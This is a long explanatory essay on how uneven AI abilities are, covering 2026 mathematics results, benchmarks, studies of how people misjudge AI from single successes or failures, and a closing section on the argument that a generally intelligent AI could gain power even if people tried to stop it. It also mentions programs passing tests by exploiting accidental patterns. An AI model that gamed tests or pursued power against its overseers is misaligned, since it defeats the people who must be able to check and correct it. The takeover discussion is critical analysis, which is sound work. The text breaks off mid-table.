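On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, puts a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge and Claude also posted a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to the *Math* page of the news site AIAIAI.FYI.

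This was the most famous of many results. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) reports from the same analysis that 95 of the top 300 problems were solved during 2026, 88 of them by AI systems or people working with AI.

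AI's results in mathematics go beyond finding counterexamples that refute conjectures. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found nearly the same share, 78 out of 372, in a collection of results that OpenAI released on 6 October. Most of the other results proved or disproved a general statement by argument.

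That collection also reports how many problems the system tried, which a count of solved problems leaves out. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems. The 372 results cover 9% of them, and since only 63% of the results were full solutions, the model completely solved about 6%. Another 27% of the results settled special cases. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

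Solving 6% of a large set of previously unsolved problems is a remarkable record, but it is a poor basis for promising anyone a solution to a particular problem. Mathematicians can tolerate a low success rate because they can discard the failures. This often takes little effort because software can check a proof written in Lean, and 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete one. Other users of AI often have no such checker and need the first answer to be right.

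### Questions that are easy for people

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, looked at the other end of the scale. They sorted AI blunders shared on social media by the skill involved, such as counting, simple arithmetic or following instructions, and wrote new questions, each meant to test a single skill. One comes with a photograph of coffee mugs, and the task is to count those in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. In another, the task is to name the colour of the third letter of every word in a neon sign.

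A question qualified only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was easy to explain, that people could answer it without expert knowledge, and that a leading model's failure would look absurd. The finished exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three variants. The variants change such things as the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

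Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best did as follows:

| Scoring rule | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Right at least once in four tries, by family | 100% |
| Right consistently, across repeated tries and variants | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

These five models could answer every question given a few tries, so their failures come from unreliability. Weaker models were far less consistent, and the difference between the last two scoring rules reached 80 percentage points for one of the 18.

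The scoring rule matters so much because small error rates add up. Suppose that a model's mistakes are random and that it makes four attempts:

| Chance of being right on one try | At least one of four right | All four right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 94% | 6% |
| 97% | over 99.99% | 89% |

Much of the contrast between the theorems and the mugs comes from scoring the theorems by the best attempt and the mugs by the worst. A model that has a 10% chance of finding a proof is very useful to a mathematician who can run it again and check the results, but one that reads a label correctly 97% of the time may be useless to a pharmacy.

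The consistency score is therefore easy to misread. The failure rate of nearly 8% that Faisal's article gives for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is the share of families on which the model was not fully consistent. On a single try, the five best models got only 2% to 4% of answers wrong. People also make mistakes when they repeat a simple task many times, so a fair comparison would hold them to the same standard.

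The exam also contains only questions that some model had already failed, so it cannot show how often models fail at easy questions in general. It is better at showing where the remaining failures are. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols, which makes sense if the model had already misread the picture. Similarly, in the memory game with hidden tokens in 2025, giving GPT-5 a written description of the pictures removed nearly all of its errors.

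The leading models have nearly caught up with people, or overtaken them, on easy questions in plain text. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions, many of them trick questions about everyday situations. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. The SimpleBench team's website used to say that people outperformed every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but the team has since crossed that statement out. The 1.8-point lead was weak evidence anyway, because the human average came from only nine people.

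Comparing the mugs with the Riemann hypothesis also calls for care because different models were involved. Alpöge used internal Claude models, while the exam's results are for other systems, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Showing that one system is jagged requires both a success and a failure from the same model.

### Uneven results within one occupation

OpenAI's researchers provide a more controlled comparison, because they give many kinds of task to coding agents from one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often those agents succeeded without human help between 1 August and 18 October. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users, though an employer might expect one engineer to do both.

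The two percentages do not isolate the kind of work, since tasks of one kind may also be longer or less clearly specified than tasks of the other. The report separately groups tasks by how long a person would need for them, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October |
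|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents over those seven months. The improvement would look too small if researchers came to trust the agents with harder work, and too large if they learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

OpenAI's earlier report in the same series, published in September, explains that an AI classifier judged the outcomes and that OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention, so whether agents "can do" half a day's research depends heavily on whether a researcher may step in. High-level planning also made up only a tiny part of the agents' output, so success rates on delegated tasks are weak evidence of how well agents would choose what to research.

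### How long a task can an AI system complete?

The research organisation METR uses the same idea of human working time to put very different tasks on one scale. Its method, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), works as follows:

1. People with the relevant expertise do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
2. AI agents attempt the same tasks.
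3. METR fits a curve to the results, which relates an agent's chance of success p to the human time t. A simple form is p = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The value of h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time.

The best models of early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Those models are long out of date, but the definition still matters because people easily misread a horizon as the task length below which an agent can be trusted. If b is 1, an agent with a 110-minute horizon reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 28 minutes, and 99% success only on tasks of just over one minute.

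The curve also gives a rough idea of how quickly OpenAI's agents improved. With b at 1 again, a rise from 23% to 46% on tasks of a fixed length means the horizon nearly tripled between March and October. The four-to-eight-hour tasks imply a somewhat larger increase. These estimates are loose because the tasks researchers delegated changed, but they suggest faster progress than a doubling every seven months.

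No single time horizon applies to all work. When METR extended the method to other fields in July 2025, AI models had horizons of an hour or more on many tests of programming and reasoning, but only about two minutes on tests of operating a computer through its screen. Self-driving cars had improved more slowly than most other systems in the comparison. Newer models have surely changed these numbers, but a horizon for software should still not be quoted as a horizon for "AI".

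Even within software, a model's measured success rate depends on how its work is scored. In METR's *Research Update* (August 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 38% of programming tasks from real projects when scored automatically. METR also checked the work for other faults that would stop a project from accepting it, such as missing tests, poor documentation and code that would be hard to maintain. It concluded that automatic scoring overestimates what agents can do. A much stronger model can still have a similar gap between passing the tests and producing work that a project would accept.

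Robotics is harder to fit on this scale, and none of the scores for theorems, puzzles or code measures physical skill. One obstacle to training robots is practice time. OpenAI Five could play for 45,000 years because many copies played at once, faster than real time. A thousand robots practising day and night would need 45 years to gather as much experience. Developers can shorten this with simulations and recordings of people, provided that the skills carry over to real cloth, wet floors and stiff drawers. A forecaster interested in plumbing or nursing has to look at how machines perform physical work rather than mathematics.

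### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure how well a model learns, in line with Chollet's definition of intelligence, whereas most benchmarks test what a model can already do. The first two versions consisted of static puzzles. The third consists of small two-dimensional games without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning, then get through a series of levels.

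When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1%. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7%, from a run that cost $26,000. OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% for the same model. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) explains that ARC Prize had recorded both figures, with different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it the task, keeps its notes and passes on its actions. The next model showed the same split:

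| Model | ARC Prize's standard harness | Harness adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI had objected to such limits in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at the benchmark's games, since the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines.

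They then changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning from earlier moves, and the other condensed the record when it grew too long. The score tripled, and GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

### Does the model or the harness have the ability?

Constantin (2026) argues for the claim in the title of *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. This objection would be decisive if OpenAI's engineers had written hints about the games into the harness, because the score would then reflect the engineers' understanding, just as Deep Blue's handmade chess knowledge reflected that of its advisers.

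But the two settings from July only let the model use its own earlier thoughts, and contained nothing about the games. A person who forgot most of their reasoning after every move would also play badly, and if a notebook fixed the problem, we would still credit the person with solving the games. If the adapted harness for GPT-6 Astra does no more than this, most of the credit belongs to the model.

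Changing the model and the harness one at a time is more informative than trying to attribute the ability to one or the other. Changing the harness added 37 points to GPT-6 Astra's score and 30 to GPT-6.2 Astra's. With the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored almost 8 points higher than GPT-6 Astra. Good memory evidently helps a strong model more than a weak one, since a harness that retained reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's low score only threefold, while GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% with its adapted harness.

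Constantin's complaint does hold for anyone who uses the model in some other way. A score of 100% measures a model and a harness together, and a company whose own software discards the model's reasoning should expect something closer to 70%. Low scores also depend on the harness. The March score of under 1% fairly described the systems that ARC Prize tested, but it may have badly understated what the models could have done with a better memory. A gap that comes from the harness can also close in an afternoon, because changing two settings is much quicker than training a new model.

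A high score is not evidence of breadth either. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that runs offline. This is slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the standard harness, although the two scores may not come from the same games. A system built to win this contest may be able to do little else. Inferring from its score that it could also prove theorems would repeat the mistake people made about chess.

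### How fast the gaps are closing

Learning has improved fastest, at least on the puzzles researchers use to measure it. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, measured with ARC Prize's own harness, rose from under 1% in March to 70% eight months later, and the winning score in the competition for the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 24% to 91% in a year. Even the November score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 cannot show that AI systems now learn as people do. Someone who learns a trade improves over months and keeps the skill for years, whereas the games are short and a model's parameters stay fixed while it plays, so what it learns is in its notes and retained reasoning.

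Progress in reliability is harder to track because *Humanity's First Exam* has so far produced results for only one date. OpenAI's rise from 23% to 46% is encouraging, but it reflects new skills as well as greater reliability. How much improvement is still needed also depends on the task. Even a model that is right 98% of the time would have to make 20 times fewer mistakes to be suitable for a task that tolerates one error in a thousand. Lists of solved problems make models look too reliable because they leave out failed attempts, and collections of blunders make them look too unreliable because people rarely share routine successes.

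Coverage improves at different rates for different kinds of task. Leading models can attempt almost any task that consists of reading and writing. They can also attempt tasks involving pictures, where the main problem is now accuracy. Physical work depends on different data and machines. Average benchmark scores are a particularly poor guide to coverage, because a task that nobody included in the benchmark cannot lower the average. Similarly, OpenAI's figures don't show how often an agent fails at choosing the next research project if researchers never ask it to choose one.

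## How people generalise from one AI success or failure

Before giving an AI system a job, most people try it on a few questions and guess how it will do on the rest, rather than studying benchmark results. The more uneven the system's abilities, the more likely these guesses are to be wrong. Researchers have measured such guesses by showing people an AI's answer to one question and asking how well they expect it to answer another.

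Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements of this kind. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, which ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles. Each judgement had three steps:

1. A participant read a question and estimated the chance that a language model would answer it correctly.
2. The participant saw how a model had answered a different question, and whether it was right.
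3. The participant estimated the chance for the first question again.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing how an AI answered one did not change people's estimate of whether it would answer the other correctly. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a small language model to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and concentrated the survey on those. By its predictions, a wrong answer about chemistry makes people doubt an AI on metabolism, but a right answer about a television sitcom doesn't affect what they expect of its arithmetic. The predicted chance that someone revises an estimate is also higher after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

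People in this survey did not credit a model with every ability after it got one thing right. That counts against the crudest version of the halo effect, though a correct answer to a multiple-choice question is not very impressive. A famous proof might raise expectations about much less related abilities, which the survey did not test.

People generalised wrongly when two questions looked alike. Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, correctly tracked which football player ended up in which position after a series of swaps. People who saw this became more confident that the model would solve a second puzzle with almost the same wording, but it got that one wrong.

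### How a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues give an example of two models that can both do arithmetic:

| Kind of question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | right | right |
| Single-variable calculus | wrong | wrong |
| Multivariable calculus | wrong | right |

Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. B is at least as good as A on every question. A user tries both and correctly concludes that A can do only arithmetic. The user also sees B solve multivariable problems, which students learn after single-variable ones, and concludes that B can do all mathematics. The user then gives A only arithmetic, and A is always right. B gets all three kinds of question and, if the three kinds are equally common, is wrong a third of the time.

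The user is worse off with B whenever a mistake costs more than a right answer is worth. If each right answer is worth £1 and each wrong answer costs £k, then for every three questions, one of each kind, A earns £1 and B earns £(2 − k), which is less than £1 when k is greater than 1.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models by comparing people's predicted beliefs with eight models' actual answers. Their score is higher when people are confident in right answers and doubtful of wrong ones, and it can give extra weight to the wrong ones. GPT-4 scored highest of the eight, at 0.569, for a user willing to rely on a model that is probably right. For a user who insists on 99% confidence, it scored lowest, at 0.379, and the small model Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392.

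This reversal is weaker evidence than it seems. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted a model on the questions it got wrong. GPT-4 and Alpaca differ by one or two percentage points of doubt, in a sample of 500 pairs of questions. The score also doesn't account for GPT-4 making fewer mistakes. The calculus example shows that a better model can do worse once people choose its tasks, but these figures don't show that GPT-4 did much harm this way.

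### Human projection

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, attribute many of these mistakes to what they call human projection, the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for an AI.

Projection starts from a sensible way to judge people. Suppose a pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. A strong pupil solves 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and a weak pupil solves 80% and 10%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives these results after a single problem:

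| What the pupil does | Chance that the pupil is strong |
|---|---|
| Solves a hard problem | 86% |
| Solves an easy problem | 55% |
| Fails a hard problem | 31% |
| Fails an easy problem | 9% |

Success on a hard problem and failure on an easy one reveal the most about a pupil, but only because strong and weak pupils find the same problems hard. If a machine's failures have nothing to do with what people find hard, failing an easy problem reveals no more about it than failing a hard one. People who judge a machine as they would a pupil therefore expect too much of it after it succeeds at something people find hard, and too little after it makes a silly mistake.

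Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from international school tests. They defined a problem's difficulty as the percentage of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT, in its version of August 2023, answered 82% correctly and failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty. They then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person:

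| | Predictions about a person | Predictions about ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted success | 64% | 80% |
| Predicted success on the easiest problems | about 85% | about 90% |
| Predicted success on the hardest problems | about 30% | about 65% |
| Change in prediction per point of difficulty | −0.65 | −0.32 |
| Change in actual success per point of difficulty | −1 | about 0 |

Participants predicted ChatGPT's average performance almost correctly, but they were wrong about where it would fail. They expected too much of it on easy problems and too little on hard ones, so they overestimated how much difficulty affected its performance. They also underestimated how much difficulty affects other people's performance, for which the figure is −1 by the definition of difficulty.

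The slope for ChatGPT is half the slope for people. Participants may have projected only partly, or they may have thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics, since a strong pupil's results fall less steeply as problems get harder. Dreyfuss and Raux checked by looking at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people. Their slope for people was −0.35, almost the same as the slope for ChatGPT, which favours the second explanation.

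In a second task, participants saw ChatGPT succeed or fail at one problem and then revised their prediction for another. A success raised their expectations by about 13 percentage points more when the problem they had seen was 80 points harder. A failure lowered their expectations by about 5 percentage points more when the problem was 68 points easier. Both effects fit human projection, although the effect for failures is much smaller.

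That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, so its score doesn't show how well current models perform. The finding is about what people believe. A new model doesn't automatically change those beliefs, but it can change whether they are wrong. If a newer model fails mostly at problems that people also find hard, human projection predicts its performance well.

### Using an AI for everything or for nothing

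Human projection can persist even after a lot of experience. Dreyfuss and Raux consider a firm that has one kind of task that is easy for people and one that is hard, and that fully projects human difficulty onto AI. The firm tries an AI on the hard tasks. If the AI beats people at them, the firm concludes that the AI has more ability than people and so must beat them at the easy tasks too. If the AI loses, the firm stops using it altogether. In this model, using the AI for only one kind of task is never stable, even when it is best for the firm.

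In a test of this, participants assigned 60 mathematics problems one by one to a person or an AI, and saw after each choice whether the answer was right. People solved 78% of the easier problems and 23% of the harder ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then chose who should do ten more problems of each kind. Giving the AI only the harder ones produces an average of 14.4 right answers, compared with 13.2 for giving it all the problems and 10.1 for giving it none.

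One group met the AI as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group met a "black box" with no human features:

| Choice | Human-like presentation | Plain presentation |
|---|---|---|
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |
| AI for the harder problems only (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |

These groups had only 59 and 58 people, so the first row compares about 20 people with 9. An earlier sample of 309 people also used the AI for everything less often with the plain presentation, but did not make the best choice more often, apparently because many had misjudged which problems were harder. For the later groups, Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the two kinds of problem "grade school" and "high school". The plain presentation also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, though this did not account for most of the effect.

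People may also rely too much on an AI without misjudging it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) analyses a worker who saves effort by using an AI while the employer bears the consequences of its mistakes. The worker will use the AI even when it is less reliable than the employer would accept. This problem grows as the AI's performance becomes more uneven, because the same benchmark score then corresponds to lower reliability in daily use.

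### Silly mistakes by a parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied the opposite error, in which people give up on a useful system. Dewey, a chatbot on a website for parents, matches each question to a stock of answers that people have checked, so its usual mistake is to give a good answer to a different question. When one parent asked which car seat to buy, Dewey explained where in the car to install one. When asked the same question in another conversation, it recommended a brand of baby food.

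Parents rated both answers equally useless, but the first is a mistake a person might make. Dreyfuss and Raux found five such pairs in real conversations, then showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were reasonable mistakes for half of the parents and unreasonable ones for the rest.

Confidence in Dewey fell 80% further after the unreasonable mistakes. Given a choice between links to the chatbot and to parenting articles, 39% of participants who had seen unreasonable mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, only about 6 people in the first group (1.3%) and about 15 in the second (3.3%) used it, so the choice of link is better evidence.

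The same chatbot, Dewey, gave all of the answers, and parents rated most of them as highly useful, so a difference in its quality cannot explain the result. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a similar finding from 2015 that people avoided an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even if they had seen it do better than a human forecaster.

### Later experiments

Another experiment did not find the expected penalty for mistakes on easy tasks. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI that drew ten diagrams and got one, three or five of them wrong. Some people saw mistakes in the simplest diagrams, and others saw them in the most complex. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the AI on a new diagram, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded.

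Average bids fell from 27 cents after one mistake to 21 cents after five. But people who had seen mistakes in simple diagrams bid only a cent or two less than those who had seen them in complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an AI with odd weaknesses if they can clearly see what they are. Their participants saw ten diagrams in order of difficulty, whereas the parents saw two puzzling answers with no visible pattern. The clarity of the pattern could explain the different results, but nobody has tested this by varying it.

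Expectations also carry over between different kinds of work. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use one simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within each task, people revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, so they were slow to correct a mistaken first impression.

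Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational user would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict. AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a model's good result in grammar is some evidence that it can plan travel, at least for someone who does not know how good the model is. How much to carry over depends on the two tasks, so a third may be too much or too little.

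People expect AI to share their preferences, as well as to find the same things difficult. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to make decisions about risk, waiting for money and sharing money, then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Each person's predictions also leaned towards their own choices. People with more experience of AI did not predict better.

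He and colleagues show that with this kind of error, improving the AI can leave its users worse off. In a simple case of their model, the harm from an AI's choice is the square of how far it is from what the user wants. The user thinks this distance is half what it really is, and so perceives only a quarter of the real harm. Deciding without the AI is as bad for the user as a harm of 10. If the AI's real harm is 48, the user perceives 12 and decides without it. If developers reduce the real harm to 36, the user perceives 9, hands over the decision and suffers 36 instead of 10.

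It is less clear how much the wording of articles about AI contributes to this. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people articles that described AI in either human or technical terms. Among the 815 people in the study, the wording made little or no difference to opinions on matters such as whether AI would replace doctors or escape human control. A separate set of articles about the dangers of AI did change opinions, so the method could detect a change.

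Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, found that short videos had a modest effect on how people rated language models' mental capacities. People who watched a video about the models as companions rated these capacities at 2.76 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. In a second study, the videos did not change how much people relied on a model's answers overall. Neither study tested whether people infer one skill from another, so the results do not contradict the experiment with "Morgan", which changed how the system looked and behaved. They do suggest that rewriting news articles would not stop people from projecting human qualities onto AI.

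### Wishful mnemonics and the language of experts

Experts can mislead themselves with words too. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that programmers were giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. These names describe what the programmer hopes the code will do, but readers take them to describe what it does. A programmer who uses such names "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself" (quoted in Mitchell). McDermott suggested renaming the code "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something.

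Wishful mnemonics are the third of four fallacies that Mitchell identified in 2021 in the way researchers think about AI:

1. Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence (the first-step fallacy).
2. What is easy for people is easy for machines, and what is hard for people is hard for machines.
3. Words for human abilities, applied to programs and tests, describe what those programs do and what those tests measure.
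4. Intelligence is all in the brain, and so can exist separately from a body.

The second pattern is projection by experts, who judge how hard a task is for machines by how hard it is for people. Researchers at DeepMind called Go one of "the most challenging of domains". The psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that charades is easier for people but was much harder for machines, since it takes acting, language and a sense of what other players are thinking.

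As an example of the third, Mitchell points to benchmarks with names such as "Reading Comprehension" and "General Language Understanding Evaluation". When programs beat the human scores on such tests, headlines said computers were getting better than people at reading. The programs had passed narrow tests, sometimes by exploiting accidental patterns in the questions. Language models have since become good at much of what those names described, but the early scores were still poor evidence of those abilities. ARC-AGI has "AGI" in its name, which could lead people to make the same mistake about a test made up of puzzles and small games.

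Of the beliefs Mitchell calls fallacies, the fourth, that intelligence is all in the brain, is the one whose label is most disputable. Language models have no bodies, yet they prove theorems and write software, so much intellectual work evidently doesn't require a body, though physical skills may.

Impressive patterns inside a model can mislead experts as well. In 2023 researchers worked out the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's internal numbers, and many people on X took this as a sign that the model understood the world. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, responded by testing a small, untrained network. They gave it noisy coordinates mixed with random numbers and still recovered a rough map from its internal numbers.

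This is a good argument against treating such a map as evidence of AGI, but it is less convincing as evidence that the language model had learned nothing interesting. Altmeyer and colleagues put the coordinates into their network themselves, while the language model learned its geography from text.

### From fluent language to thought

In ordinary life, someone who talks clearly about a subject has usually thought about it. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues warn against assuming the same of machines. They distinguish formal competence, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, which is using language to do things in the world, such as reasoning or keeping track of a situation. People can lose most of their formal competence and still reason. Some patients with severe damage to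 the language areas of the brain can barely speak or understand a sentence, but can still do arithmetic and play chess.

Mahowald and colleagues describe two opposite mistakes: inferring that a model thinks well because it writes well, and inferring that it has learned little about language because it reasons badly. Both inferences were wrong about early language models, which wrote grammatical sentences long before they could reliably solve mathematical problems.

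Fluency is a poor guide to whether a language model's answer is right, just as success on an easy question reveals little about a pupil. A person who doesn't know the answer often hesitates or becomes vague, but a model may write just as smoothly when it is wrong. If right and wrong answers are equally likely to be fluent, fluency provides no evidence of whether an answer is right.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which strengthens the impression that they think. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* points out that this text may not describe the process that produced the answer, and that users often see only a summary or a label such as "reflecting". It also cites a finding that an explanation can increase trust even if its content is random. But writing out the steps does make answers more accurate, and a reader can check whether each step of a proof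 follows, whatever process produced it.

### When one result is a guide to another

Inferring one ability from another is reasonable when the two are known to go together in that kind of system. Suppose someone has tested 100 similar models on contracts and on tax. Of the 60 that passed the contracts test, 54 also passed the tax test, compared with 10 of the 40 that failed on contracts. A new model of this kind has a 64% chance of passing the tax test if its contracts result is unknown, and a 90% chance if it passed on contracts. But if 39 of the 60 that passed on contracts and 26 of the 40 that failed had passed the tax test, the chance would be 65% either way. Success on contracts, however impressive, would then be no evidence about tax.

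*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that an exam designed for people is a valid test of a model only if the model misunderstands things in the same ways people do. Otherwise the model can answer the exam's questions correctly without grasping the concept behind them. The paper found many such cases in literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases. It tested models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but the condition for a valid exam applies to any model.

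The difficulty of a task for humans can help predict whether an AI will succeed at it, provided there is evidence that the two are related. ChatGPT's results on the school problems were unrelated to human difficulty. In software, however, METR and OpenAI both found that agents succeed less often at tasks that take people longer. Someone who projects human difficulty onto an agent, and so expects it to struggle with a week-long programming project, is probably right to do so.

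If a system already exists, testing it on the intended task is often easier than inferring its performance from other tasks. A model that fails 10% of the time has only about a 4% chance of getting 30 independent trials right, so 30 successes in a row are good evidence that its failure rate is below 10%. Showing to the same standard that it fails less than once in a thousand trials takes more than 3,000 successes in a row, so people who worry about rare failures usually have to rely partly on evidence from other tasks.

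## The argument from general intelligence to power over the world

Nobody can test a machine that does not exist yet, so people who fear that a future AI will take over the world have to argue from a description of it. The description usually starts with general intelligence, and the argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a capacity for cross-domain optimisation, meaning that they can bring about the outcomes they prefer in many different areas.
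2. AI developers will build a machine that has far more of this capacity than people have.
3. More of the capacity brings better results at any goal.
4. Gaining power is a goal like any other, so the machine could gain power even if people tried to stop it.

This argument is about what the machine could do, not whether it would want power. It also compares the machine with people as they are now, although by then other companies and governments may have machines almost as good. Many defenders therefore add that the leading machine would improve too fast for anyone to catch up, a scenario nicknamed "foom". Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about it on a blog in late 2008 and in person in 2011, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, and their disagreement still shapes the discussion.

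### Does the word "intelligence" explain anything?

In *The Futility of Intelligence*, Alexander Kruel proposed a simple test for such arguments, which is to delete the word "intelligence" from a claim that an AI will achieve something through its intelligence and see whether the claim becomes less informative. For example, "an AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and conquer the world" becomes "an AI will invent nanotechnology and conquer the world", which Kruel thinks tells us just as much. Another version replaces "intelligence" with "magic". The claim that an AI will gain vast abilities within weeks by magic sounds ridiculous, but the original claim gave no more detail about how this would happen.

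The blogger Scott Alexander replied under Kruel's post that "fast" does explain why a cheetah wins a race, because it rules out other explanations, such as a head start or lazy opponents. Similarly, someone who credits General Lee's victories to his intelligence is denying that he won through luck, a bigger army or better weapons. An explanation can be useful without describing the muscles or brain cells involved.

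Alexander is right that the word can be informative. But we can time a cheetah on another day, whereas we may be inferring a general's intelligence from the same victories we want it to explain. Another participant in the discussion asked what we should think of a general who wins four evenly matched battles in a row. Suppose a brilliant general always wins such battles and an ordinary one wins half of them, and so has a 1/16 chance of winning all four. The four wins then raise the chance that the general is brilliant to 94% if half of all generals are brilliant, but only to 14% if one in a hundred is.

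Alexander's estimate was roughly the higher figure. The other participant answered that Alexander was overlooking several things, including the halo effect and survivorship bias: we hear about the generals who won but not about equally good ones who lost. Even a brilliant general may be brilliant only at tactics. In the participant's story, the winning general suggests that the country make him president.

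Alexander then compared people with dogs. A dog would make a terrible general, even if someone read it Clausewitz's *On War*, and it would also be a terrible chess player, politician and chef. People do better at all of these, and Alexander expected a machine with more general intelligence to do better than people in the same way. The comparison is good evidence that people have a broad advantage over dogs, but that evidence comes from watching both try many things, which nobody has done with such a machine.

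Another reader pointed out a case where deleting the word does lose something. Suppose an AI takes over by doing something that no human can foresee. Only a few of the countless unforeseeable things it could do would lead to power, so we need a name for whatever allows it to find those few. Similarly, someone who cannot predict Kasparov's moves can still predict that he will win. That is reasonable because he has a long record of winning at chess. For a machine with no record of gaining power, saying "it will find a way because it is intelligent" only repeats the prediction. Kruel's test is most useful for asking which abilities the machine would use and what evidence there is that it would have them.

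### Three meanings in one argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains the best-known version of the argument. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) finds three meanings of "intelligence" in the book and claims that different steps rely on different ones:

| Meaning | What it supports | What it does not support |
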